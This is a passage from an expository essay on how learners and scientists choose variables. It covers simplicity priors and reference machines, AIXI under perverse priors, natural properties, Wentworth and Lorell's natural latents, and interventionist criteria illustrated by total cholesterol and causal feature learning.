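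The researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets. If a network predicts the labels well, the network and a short record of corrections to its predictions can replace the full list of labels. For most of the tables and for the image collections they tried, the network and corrections together were much shorter than the plain list. This let them reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were uniformly random.

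To test the built-in biases of convolutional networks, Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables, including data on airline delays and clicks, into small images and trained the networks on them. These networks are designed for pictures, where neighbouring pixels are usually related. The neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated, but the networks still did well.

In another experiment, they measured the probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions. For example, (2 + i) × i generates 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest expression for a sequence got longer. Even versions of the smaller model GPT-2 with random weights, which had not been trained on any text, gave higher probability to repetitive strings made from two symbols.

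All this is strong evidence against the uniform average as a description of the problems people set. It also helps explain why one architecture can work in so many fields. But it gives less support to any particular choice of variables. People decided which records to keep and which features were worth measuring, so the datasets' simplicity may partly reflect those earlier choices. A preference for simplicity can also lead to the wrong variable, as it did with Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset.

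Another assumption is that unseen data will be like the data so far. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if one chooses among 100 million models using 20,000 held-back examples, the chosen model's error on new data will, with more than 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. This holds only if the new data come from the same source as the held-back examples. If all the held-back emeralds are from before 2030, a model that predicts green and a model that predicts grue get the same score.

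Simplicity favors the "green" model over the "grue" model only in a language that starts with "green", where defining "grue" requires a date. Goldblum and colleagues also had to choose a language. They built their expressions for the GPT-3 test from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. With other building blocks, other sequences would have had the short expressions.

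### The choice of reference machine

Ray Solomonoff's universal prior is the most ambitious attempt to measure simplicity without favouring a particular subject matter. It uses a universal computer U, which is one that can emulate any other computer if it has the right program. Feed U random bits. The prior probability of a string x is the probability that U's output begins with x:

M_U(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over the shortest programs p that make U's output begin with x

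"Shortest" here means that no shorter beginning of p produces x. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so strings with short programs get most of the probability.

This prior depends on U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. If V is another computer, and K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the complexities of x on each, then

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c is the length of a program that makes U behave like V. As *Law without law* (2017) explains, c does not depend on x, and a corresponding inequality holds for the probabilities. Researchers often cite this to justify picking a universal computer arbitrarily and defining everything in terms of it.

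In prediction, a bad choice of universal computer adds only a limited number of mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Suppose a program of k bits on a universal computer U generates the sequence we are trying to predict. However much of the sequence we have seen, the predictor based on U gives that part a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ. The predictor makes a mistake when it gives the next bit a probability of ½ or less. Each mistake at least halves the probability of the sequence so far, so there can be at most k mistakes. On another universal computer V, the limit is k plus the length of a program that makes V behave like U.

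But the limit can be as high as one likes. For any finite string, even a record of everything a learner will ever observe, one can build a universal computer that prints the string when its first input bit is 0 and runs the remaining bits as an ordinary program when the first bit is 1. On this computer the string has a complexity of one bit and a probability of at least ½.

Suppose that the program for "all emeralds are green" is 20 bits shorter than the program for "all emeralds are grue" on an ordinary computer, because the grue program has to contain a date. The prior then favours green by about a million to one. On a computer designed by people who speak of grue and bleen, it favours grue by the same ratio. Observations before 2030 don't change either ratio.

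In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller looked for a principle that would pick out the natural computers. He reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to emulate, and considered a process in which universal computers emulate each other at random. If the process settled into a stable distribution, the share of time spent on each computer would measure how natural it is, and one could average the computers' priors using those shares as weights.

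Müller proved that no stable distribution exists on the set of all computers. His abstract, reprinted in the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), suggests that every other attempt to get rid of the constants must fail in principle. He did find that restricting the process to certain classes of computers can remove some of the dependence, but someone still has to choose the class.

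If no relabelling of the strings is better than any other, a neutral prior must give every string the same probability. No probability distribution can do this, because there are infinitely many strings.

### When the prior controls the evidence

The limit on mistakes holds for a predictor that sees the next bit regardless of what it predicts. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so the choice of reference machine can do more damage. The standard theoretical example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which uses a universal prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter studied how AIXI behaves under badly chosen priors in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes three such priors.

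The "indifference prior" uses the same swap as grue. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and cares only about the next two steps. The construction modifies an ordinary universal computer that simulates environments so that it reads two extra bits at the start of each program. The new computer flips the agent's first action if the first bit is 1, and its second action if the second bit is 1. Every environment then comes in four equally probable versions, which turn any plan, such as 0 then 1, into 00, 01, 10 and 11, once each. All plans therefore have the same expected reward. The new computer is still universal, and its programs are two bits longer. The proof no longer works if the agent starts to care about later steps while the computer stays the same.

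Under the "dogmatic prior", AIXI follows any computable policy the prior's designer picks, as long as the policy's expected future reward does not get too close to zero. The prior assigns a very high probability to any departure from the policy ending all reward, so the agent never departs and never learns that this is false. The "Gödel prior" prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from acting at all.

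Nobody would choose these deliberately perverse priors for a working system, but they are universal, so universality alone can't justify a starting point. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can reduce the problem, such as through Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. This helps in the long run, but the probabilities still start from the prior, so the choice of prior can matter a lot to an agent with little time to learn.

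### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every learner needs a bias but deny that this leaves all learning algorithms equally unjustified. They argue that many standard algorithms take both data and a model, which is a set of candidate hypotheses, as inputs. The model contains the bias, and one can then ask whether the algorithm makes good use of the model it is given.

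The simplest case is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. With N candidates and n independent examples from the same source, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln N / 2n)

With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, that distance is 2.6 percentage points. An algorithm that picks the candidate with the most errors comes within the same distance of the worst candidate. This is a good reason to prefer the first algorithm, whatever the source of the examples is like. The same reasoning favours cross-validation over its opposite.

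The guarantee is relative to the million candidates. If none of them uses a helpful variable, the best may do no better than a coin toss. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly argues that an algorithm can have a justification relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute one. A team that describes emeralds as green or blue and one that describes them as grue or bleen can both use the formula, and it works equally well for both until 2030. After that the guarantee applies to neither team, because the new emeralds no longer come from the source that supplied the examples.

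In discussing what justifies the model, Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on Elliott Sober's criticism of David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who argued that all induction presupposes that nature is uniform. Sober replied that although every inductive inference needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. This makes the view that the choice must be accepted as given less troubling. An engineer can take the joint encoders for granted while testing the camera, and test the encoders later.

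But each test then rests on something else that the engineer has accepted. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this threatens an endless regress, and say that it soon leads out of machine learning and into the general problem of induction. (Some epistemologists hold that people are entitled to certain starting points, or "hinges", without having evidence for them.)

They also admit that deep learning fits their account less well. The model is clear when it is a list of a million candidates. In a neural network, the details of training also act as a bias, so it is hard to separate the algorithm from the model, and hard to say exactly what someone who trusts the network has accepted as given.

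## The view that the structure of the world fixes the variables

The words "green" and "grue" could be symmetrical without the properties themselves being on a par. Many philosophers hold that the world has divisions of its own and that good variables follow them, as a good carver, in Plato's comparison, cuts at the natural joints. If so, a community that had always said "grue" would still be wrong to expect blue emeralds from 2030, however entrenched the word was.

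### Natural properties and natural kinds

David Lewis gave this view its modern form in 1983. He began by assuming that every set of actual or possible things corresponds to a property. Any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so sharing properties can't explain resemblance, a conclusion close to that of the ugly duckling theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* quotes his complaint that properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well".

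Lewis therefore singled out a small minority of properties as natural. In one of his comparisons, cited in Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, negative charge is far more natural than the property of either being negatively charged or belonging to a spoon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, people who use the notion think that green would be more natural than grue even if intelligent life had never existed, so "natural" here doesn't mean free of human influence.

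For Lewis, the perfectly natural properties are the fundamental ones, and it is largely up to physics to find them. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions are in terms of the fundamental ones. This is a bit like Kolmogorov complexity, except that the world's fundamental properties fix the language in which length is measured. Lewis therefore has a reason to reject a language in which "grue" has a shorter definition than "green", while Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to reject a computer on which "grue" has the shorter program.

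It is unclear whether anyone could measure naturalness this way. Theodore Sider worried that green and grue might both have only infinitely long definitions in fundamental terms, which would make them equally natural. Physicists have to discover the fundamental properties using instruments that record some variables and not others, so the circularity argument applies to them too. Lewis's theory gives a standard for the right choice of variables, but a learner could meet it without being able to tell. Other philosophers deny that there is any naturalness to discover, and think that people who call properties natural are projecting human purposes onto the world.

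A related idea is the natural kind, a grouping such as zinc that reflects the structure of nature rather than anyone's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists several proposed criteria, including that natural kinds should support inductive inferences. Some philosophers add that one kind should not shade smoothly into another. The chemical elements fit both criteria well. A chlorine atom has 17 protons and an argon atom has 18, and no atom can have a number in between.

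Biology is a harder case for this view. John Dupré argues that living things can be sorted in countless ways, which often cut across one another and can be equally legitimate. Gardeners count calla lilies as lilies, while botanists exclude them from the genus *Lilium*, but on Dupré's view both groupings can follow real similarities. If he is right, the world rules out many choices of variables but leaves more than one that is legitimate.

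### Three possible foundations

Most learners need variables for everyday objects more than for fundamental physics. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, asks in *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* why a water bottle seems like a natural thing to pick out but its left half doesn't. He divides the possible answers into three types.

The first is translatability. An agent has reason to use concepts that other agents can match to their own, because language would not work otherwise. It also has reason to use concepts that will still make sense in its own later, better model of the world.

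On this view, the structure of the environment determines which variables are useful to an agent. In a gas, chaotic motion soon wipes out almost everything a slightly imprecise measurement could reveal about the molecules, except for a few summaries such as temperature and pressure. Those summaries would therefore be useful to a very wide range of agents, whatever they were trying to predict.

The third is the structure of minds. Perhaps the great majority of weight settings that give a network a low loss share the same internal interfaces, so many different training processes would produce those interfaces. Wentworth says this might not be true. One of his readers doubts that such interfaces would match human concepts, because people regroup their concepts depending on the context. The networks that drew the same skull did so from very different internal encodings, which also suggests that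 a low loss alone doesn't determine which interfaces a network has.

Wentworth's ideal is to develop all three and show that they give the same answer. So far, translatability has the most developed mathematics.

### When one agent's variables translate into another's

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. The data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of observations, but they may explain the observations with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask under what conditions Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses.

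Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent variable Λ accounts for everything the two parts have to do with each other. This is the mediation condition. Once the value of Λ is known, the parts are independent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The other condition is redundancy, which means that each part on its own is enough to work out the latent variable:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the parts are the detailed molecular states of two well-separated chunks. Either chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk give almost no further information about those in the other. A full list of the velocities in the first chunk would also mediate, but nobody could work it out from the second chunk. A variable that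 records only whether the gas is hot or cold can be worked out from either chunk, but it doesn't mediate, because the chunks still have a more exact temperature in common.

The central theorem is that any latent variable that mediates determines any latent variable that is redundant. To see why, suppose that Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, but that knowing Λ leaves Λ′ equally likely to be 0 or 1. Because Λ′ is redundant, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′, so given Λ, each is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the two parts are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) would disagree half the time, which is impossible if both equal Λ′. So knowing Λ can't leave Λ′ uncertain.

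If Alice's latent variable is natural, and therefore redundant, Bob's determines it because his mediates. If Bob's is also natural, each determines the other, so the two contain exactly the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that nothing else gives Alice this guarantee. Bob is allowed to use the whole of X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ trivially mediates: once it is known, X₂ has nothing more to reveal about it. For the same reason, he could use X₂. Alice's variable has to be a function of whichever one he picks, so it has to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition. (The proof assumes from the start that her variable mediates. As a reader of the forum version of *Natural Latents* pointed out, she could otherwise use a constant, which is a function of everything and explains nothing.)

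The guarantee determines what information the variables contain, but not which coordinates express it. For a gas that can expand and exchange heat, the natural latent consists of temperature, pressure and the number of molecules per unit volume. Any two of these give the third, so each pair expresses the natural latent equally well. Likewise, the robot arm's angles θ₁ and θ₂ contain the same information as θ₁ and θ₁ + θ₂, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either pair, even though the two pairs can differ in which causal claims are true.

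### Regrouping the same data

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this assumption crucial, and a small example shows how much the theorem depends on it.

Let S, N₁ and N₂ be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two sensors each record a common signal S and their own noise, so the parts are (S, N₁) and (S, N₂). Either part reveals S, and the parts are independent given S, so S is the natural latent.

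Now put S in one part and both noise bits in the other. The data still contain the same three bits, but the parts have nothing in common. A natural latent would have to be a function of S and also a function of N₁ and N₂, and only a constant is both. Other groupings give other answers:

| First part | Second part | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| S, N₁ | S, N₂ | S |
| S | N₁, N₂ | only a constant |
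| N₁, S | N₁, N₂ | N₁ |
| S XOR N₁, S | S XOR N₁, N₂ | S XOR N₁ |

The variable in the last row, S XOR N₁, is related to S as grue is to green. The theorem holds for every row, so two agents who both use the last grouping can be sure of translating S XOR N₁. But if Alice uses the first grouping and Bob uses the last, they have no such guarantee, and Alice could infer nothing about S from S XOR N₁ alone.

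A sensible division of the data can also make a natural latent disappear. Suppose that one part of the data lists the positions of all the molecules in an ideal gas, and the other lists all their velocities. In a closed container of fixed size, the molecules are spread evenly at any temperature, so their positions are independent of their velocities, and the only natural latent is a constant. Temperature, which was the natural latent when the parts were chunks of space, is not one under this division.

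### When the conditions hold only approximately

Even if everyone agrees on how to divide the data into two parts, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some function of the first part always equals some function of the second, and the two parts are independent given that function's value. Most real data don't meet these conditions.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a companion post to the paper, gives the example of three flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but one flip isn't enough to work it out. A natural latent would have to be something that a single flip reveals, so it could only be a relabelling of that flip, which the other two flips don't reveal. The three flips therefore have no natural latent, even approximately. With 1,000 flips divided into two batches of 500, either batch gives a good estimate of the bias, so the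 bias is approximately a natural latent.

The theorem still holds when the conditions are slightly off. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let ε_med be the information that the two parts still have in common once Λ is known, and ε_red the most uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing either part. Then the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known is

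H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

*Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a short proof using standard inequalities.

In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Every possible bias is equally likely beforehand. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, mostly because of coins that are almost fair. The flips are exactly independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0, and the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

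This tolerance doesn't extend to the assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. In the forum discussion of the paper, Wentworth acknowledged that the theorems can fail when the agents agree only approximately, although he said that a version based on Solomonoff's prior avoids the problem. The limitation matters because separately trained systems hardly ever agree exactly.

Variables like the coin's bias pose another difficulty, because no finite number of flips can determine the bias exactly. Wentworth and Lorell handle these with a looser, "stochastic" definition of redundancy, under which the other part adds almost nothing about the latent variable once one part is known. They hoped to prove that whenever an approximate natural latent exists under this definition, there is also one that each part nearly determines. Their first proof had a fatal flaw. Lorell (2026) reports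 a new one in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, produced with the help of language models and checked by the proof-verification program Lean.

The new proof shows that the total error grows by at most a constant factor. Contributors soon reduced that factor from 1,771 to 96, but a total error of 0.01 bits could still become 0.96 bits. If the two parts have only one bit of information in common, a variable with a constant value does almost as well. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2, which would make the result far more useful.

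### What supports the agreed division

Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require it. They defend such divisions mainly by arguing that the exact choice of parts tends not to matter. Neighbouring regions of a gas affect each other directly, but if the chosen regions are far enough apart, many different choices give approximately the same natural latent. An agent therefore doesn't have to find exactly the right regions.

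This is good evidence that temperature doesn't depend on the fine details of the division. But these are all divisions of space, and dividing the gas into positions and velocities gives a different result. So the argument assumes that location is a better way to group data than the alternatives. Lewis would have accepted that, since spatiotemporal relations were the only kind of perfectly natural relation he was sure existed. But a learner that has to justify its variables from scratch would have to justify location too.

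Perhaps the learner could choose the division by looking for groupings that allow low-dimensional summaries. Wentworth says in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that, empirically, people can pick chunks of the world so that such a summary captures what matters far away. In the three-bit example, this criterion would rule out putting S in one part and the noise in the other. It would not decide between the other three groupings, since each has a natural latent of exactly one bit.

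The companion post describes a similar circularity with dogs. Which animals count as dogs depends on the general properties of dogs, and those properties depend on which animals count. The post compares this to an ordinary clustering algorithm, which guesses the groups, works out their typical properties, reassigns the animals and repeats. Such an algorithm can settle on more than one answer, but in practice there are few possible answers, and different runs mostly agree. The clusters also stay the same when the features change, because one can recognise a dog from its face, fur, bark or genome.

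That robustness seems to be a real fact about dogs, and it is the view's best argument against the claim that concepts are mere conventions. Still, the post requires only a "typical wide variety" of features. The word "typical" matters because, by Watanabe's theorem, there would be no clusters if every possible predicate counted equally.

A single atom doesn't reveal whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. In a discussion under the post, Wentworth agreed that the redundancy condition, which requires every part to reveal the latent variable, is too strict for most everyday concepts. A weaker condition would require only that most random samples of 2% of the atoms reveal it. But he noted that the obvious way to make this precise fails, because one can use XOR to hide information in combinations of atoms, so that every 2% sample reveals it but no single atom does.

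The post's broadest argument comes from language. There are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort all possible one-megabyte images into dogs and non-dogs, yet people usually learn the word "dog" from one to five examples. They must therefore already share a short list of candidate meanings. This is strong evidence that people divide the world in similar ways, but their similar brains and bodies could explain the agreement just as well as divisions in the world itself could.

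## The view that interventions fix the variables

A third view judges variables by experiments. Similar brains might lead people to agree about which animals are dogs, but their agreement doesn't determine how an experiment turns out. The view draws on the interventionist theory of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the theory's basic idea is that if C really causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should change E. On this view, a variable is good if manipulating it has a definite effect on other variables.

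### Total cholesterol

Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines introduced the standard example of a bad variable in 2004. Blood carries cholesterol in two main forms, LDL and HDL. In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL protects against it, but doctors measure only the total. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient's risk score is LDL minus HDL. A patient with 150 units of LDL and 50 of HDL has a total of 200 and a score of 100. A patient with 120 and 80 also has a total of 200, but a score of 40. So the effect on risk of setting someone's total to 200 is undefined, because it depends on how much of the total is LDL.

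*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial in which diets keep total cholesterol high in one group and at a medium level in the other, and the medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. This doesn't show that lowering total cholesterol prevents heart disease, because a different diet could produce the same medium total with a worse mixture of cholesterol types. Better randomisation wouldn't help, since, as Spirtes points out in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, nothing in a randomised experiment reveals this kind of ambiguity.

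Adding HDL and LDL together is not wrong in itself. Eberhardt notes in *Causal Macro Variables* that the total would be a perfectly good cause of heart disease if both had the same effect on it. The total may also be a good variable for studying some other disease.

A bad variable can reverse the apparent direction of causation. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, suppose that HDL causes one disease, LDL causes another, and the two vary independently. The diseases are then unrelated in the whole population. But among patients with the same total cholesterol, those with more HDL have less LDL, so the diseases are related. Two independent causes of a common effect normally produce this pattern, so standard algorithms for inferring causes from data identify the diseases as causes of total cholesterol.

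Casini and colleagues also show that the mistake can sometimes be detected from data. A real common effect would normally have random variation of its own. The total has none, because all its variation comes from HDL and LDL and is also passed on to the diseases. Statistical methods can detect this if the random variation doesn't follow a bell curve. These methods assume that real effects have variation of their own, so they too rely on a belief about causes.

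### Criteria for good variables

James Woodward, whose 2003 book gave interventionism its best-known form, later proposed criteria for choosing variables. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven:

- There is a clear answer to what would happen if someone changed the variable.
- Changing it has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest.
- One could, at least in principle, change it independently of the other variables.
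- The variables satisfy the causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, each variable is independent of everything that isn't its effect.
- The causal relationships are as close to deterministic as possible.
- The relationships stay stable when background conditions change.
- The resulting causal graph, which draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, is accurate.

Total cholesterol fails the second criterion when the outcome is heart disease. A set containing HDL, LDL and the total fails the third, since nobody can change the total while holding the other two fixed. Woodward defends the criteria as means to causal explanation and doesn't claim that they pick out the world's natural properties. The seventh criterion is hard to use as a test, because an investigator who could already check the graph's accuracy would have little left to discover.

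Dong develops the first two criteria. In a study of X's effect on Y, an ideal intervention on X overrides X's usual causes, affects Y only through X, and is statistically independent of Y's other causes. Dong calls an intervention well defined for a particular study if the effect of X on Y would be definite under conceivable ideal interventions and researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they actually have.

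An intervention can be conceivable without being feasible. Nobody can double the Moon's distance from the Earth, but we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen to the tides. Changing someone's race is harder to conceive, because people disagree about what race is. It could mean changing the person's genes or changing their upbringing, and these might have quite different effects on the outcome.

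Few variables in biology or the social sciences have exactly the same effect everywhere. Dong gives the example of biodiversity, which may work as a cause of an ecosystem's stability only when comparing ecosystems whose species interact in roughly similar ways. He would keep such a variable if the inconsistency is tolerable, because coarse variables are often easier to measure and apply more widely.

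But the definition of an ideal intervention already refers to a set of variables. Dong acknowledges that the standard framework assumes this set is suitable and has no procedure for checking whether it is.

### One system, two causal graphs

Let e₁ and e₂ be independent random quantities, and let

A = e₁

B = A + e₂

A causes B, so the graph has one arrow. We can also describe the same system by A and V, where V = B − A. V equals e₂, so changing A doesn't affect it, and this graph has no arrows. The two descriptions contain the same information, because each pair of variables determines the other.

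Suppose that e₁ is 1 and e₂ is 2, so that A is 1, B is 3 and V is 2. Here is what three actions do:

| Action | Result | Described by A and B | Described by A and V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 5 | A = 5, B = 7, V = 2 | sets A, which changes B | sets A, which changes nothing else |
| Hold B at 10 | A = 1, B = 10, V = 9 | sets B alone | sets V to 10 − A |
| Hold V at 10 | A = 1, B = 11, V = 10 | sets B to A + 10 | sets V alone |

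Holding B at 10 gives V the value 9 when A is 1, but 6 when A is 4. So in the second description, this action sets V by a rule that depends on A, rather than to a constant. Likewise, in the first description, holding V at 10 means setting B by a rule that depends on A. Both descriptions predict every result correctly if their users translate the actions correctly, but they differ in which actions count as changing only one variable.

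The textbook robot arm has this structure, with A as the upper arm's direction, V as the elbow angle, and B as the forearm's direction relative to the table. Its elbow motor sets V, so an engineer has a good reason to use A and V. The engineer would have the same reason to use A and B with the belt-driven version.

Spirtes makes the general point with two particles on a line, whose positions P₁ and P₂ are independent. He redescribes them using C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes both C and D, to 3 and 6. Lowering C to 4 while keeping D at 8 requires moving both particles, to 0 and 4. An action that changes only one variable in either description therefore changes both in the other. If the positions have equal variances, C and D also have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and no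 hidden common cause connects them. This violates the causal Markov condition in its usual form.

One argument for treating the positions as the right variables is that the particles are in different places. Changing C alone requires two coordinated movements, and if these must happen simultaneously in distant places, no signal could travel fast enough to coordinate them. Spirtes grants that this might settle the example, but he doesn't think it settles the general question, because GDP and inflation aren't in separate places, nor are most psychological traits. He adds that a prediction about what a manipulation would do applies even if the manipulation happens by accident. It is also often unclear which variable a real action manipulates. For example, one drug might change only LDL, while another might change total cholesterol and leave the difference between LDL and HDL the same.

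### Whether simplicity or interventions can decide

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models, a broad class that includes the case of A and B. He takes Spirtes's result to suggest that there is no "correct" set of causal variables, and asks how far interventions or a preference for simpler causal systems could help to choose one. He says that the indistinguishability is quite general in this class, though it may look forced in a small example. For the sake of argument, he assumes that the system settles after every intervention. If the variables are not identifiable even then, there is even less hope for this approach in a system that never settles.

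Simplicity has some appeal because bad variables can make causes much harder to find. Spirtes takes a system with a single arrow from A to B, redescribes it using two mixtures of A and B, and gets a graph in which each mixture causes the other. When he wrote, he knew of no provably reliable algorithm for finding graphs with both such loops and correlated errors.

But in the case of A, B and V, a preference for fewer arrows would favour V over B, because A and V have no arrow between them. The same trick works for any linear system without loops. One can always describe it by its independent noise terms, here e₁ and e₂, which have no arrows between them at all. A rule that always prefers the fewest arrows would therefore remove the causal relationships that the variables were supposed to help describe. If we add a requirement to keep the relationships we care about, those concerns do part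 of the choosing. Nor does the absence of arrows always pick out one description. Spirtes notes that if the noise is Gaussian, infinitely many redescriptions satisfy a weak form of the causal Markov condition. (Whether other kinds of data can identify latent causal variables is a separate question.)

Interventions could settle which variables to use if we could tell, before choosing any, which actions change only one variable. Spirtes gives an example with two independent bits, A and B, and a third variable C = A XOR B. Suppose A and B are both 0, so C is 0, and someone sets C to 1. If the description uses A and C, changing C alone means keeping A fixed and flipping B, but if it uses B and C, it means keeping B fixed and flipping A. Anything that depends on A will respond differently in the two cases. If C is the only variable in the description, neither way of changing it is more natural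 than the other.

So it seems that "an intervention on one variable" has no definition until the other variables are chosen. We can still specify an action without them, such as pressing a certain key, and record what happens. But we can't specify that the action changed one thing and left everything else alone, because "everything else" means the other variables in some description. Sofia had the same difficulty in the dialogue about A and B. Before she could say whether Omar had set B properly, she had to decide what he was supposed to leave alone.

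We could instead look for the simplest control mechanism, but which one seems simplest depends on the variables we start with. In the textbook arm, holding B steady while the shoulder moves takes extra machinery that measures A. Someone who starts with A and B, however, could say that the ordinary elbow motor is more complicated, since it adds A to its setting. The same problem arises with the instrument that has a built-in clock and lights up for grue things. One mechanism may well really be simpler, but that claim relies on a physical description of the mechanism, and so on variables chosen earlier.

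The choice of variables isn't arbitrary in practice, because once an agent's motors are in place, relabelling them won't change what they do. Interventions can therefore give us good reasons to prefer one set of variables, but only relative to the available actions.

### Starting from a detailed description

Two other approaches start from a detailed description, such as the pixels of an image, and look for coarser variables that would respond to interventions in the same way.

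Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a consistency condition for this in 2017. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a post that explains their paper, applies it to cholesterol. Suppose the detailed model contains LDL, HDL and the risk score, while the coarse model contains only total cholesterol and the score. One can set LDL and HDL in the detailed model, then summarise the result in coarse terms. Or one can first summarise the intervention as setting total cholesterol, then use the coarse model to predict the result. The coarse model is consistent if both methods always give the same result.

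The two routes disagree if the score is LDL minus HDL. The first gives 100 for one way of reaching 200 and 40 for another, while the second must give the same answer for both. The routes would agree if the score were LDL plus HDL. The condition also requires every coarse intervention to correspond to at least one detailed intervention. When someone fixes further variables in the detailed model, the matching coarse intervention must keep what was already fixed.

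Whether a coarse variable passes depends on which interventions are allowed. If LDL were always three times HDL, whatever people ate, the risk score would be half of total cholesterol, and total cholesterol would pass. If a new drug changed that ratio, total cholesterol would fail.

We can also use the condition to choose between B and V if we already have a list of interventions. Suppose the list comes from the first description and includes holding B at 10. Setting A, V or both to constants can't reproduce this across a population, because V has to vary with A, so the description in terms of A and V fails. If the list comes from the second description and includes holding V at 10, the description in terms of A and B fails for the same reason. The choice therefore depends on the list, and whoever writes the list has already used one of the two variables.

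The detailed model needs justification too. The post admits that this feels like "turtles all the way down" and suggests stopping at a model that people already trust, such as physics or a known computation. This is a reasonable place to stop, but it is a foundationalist answer to the regress, because the consistency condition does not justify the model at the bottom.

### Grouping inputs that have the same effect

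In causal feature learning, Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona build the coarse variables instead of testing ones that somebody has proposed. Their rule is to put two detailed inputs in the same group if setting either one would give the same probabilities for every outcome. For images i₁ and i₂ and a behaviour T, this means

P(T = t | do(i₁)) = P(T = t | do(i₂)) for every value t

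where "do" means that someone imposes the image from outside. The coarse cause is a variable whose value says which group the image belongs to.

Eberhardt's example uses images that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The horizontal bar affects the behaviour, T. The vertical bar only predicts it, because a hidden factor influences both the image and the behaviour. Someone who only observes would sort the images into four groups, in which the probability that T = 0 is 1, 0.66, 0.33 and 0. When an experimenter imposes the images, only two groups remain, with probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. The vertical bar no longer predicts T, because the experimenter chooses the images independently of the hidden factor.

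Testing every possible image this way would be impractical. By the Causal Coarsening Theorem, however, the experimental groups can almost always be formed by merging the observational groups. The exceptions require exact coincidences in the probabilities and form a set of measure zero. A researcher can therefore learn the four groups from observational data and then run a few experiments to find which differences between them are causal. The theorem assumes discrete data, no feedback from effect to cause, and a technical condition on the hidden factors.

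Chalupka and three colleagues applied the method to wind and sea-surface temperature data from the equatorial Pacific and recovered El Niño, a familiar climate pattern, from the data alone. This is good evidence that the method can find useful coarse variables. But nobody set the winds experimentally, so the result is weaker evidence that the groups are causal.

Causal feature learning partly avoids the problem with "an intervention on one variable", because the experimenter sets the whole image and doesn't need to say which part of it changed alone. The boundary around the image and the outcome T still have to come from somewhere. In the cholesterol example, an experimenter who could set LDL and HDL together would group 150 and 50 with 170 and 70, since both pairs have a risk score of 100. For a disease that depended on the total, the groups would be different. (Grouping states by their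 value to an agent is a further proposal, and belongs to the view that goals fix the variables.)

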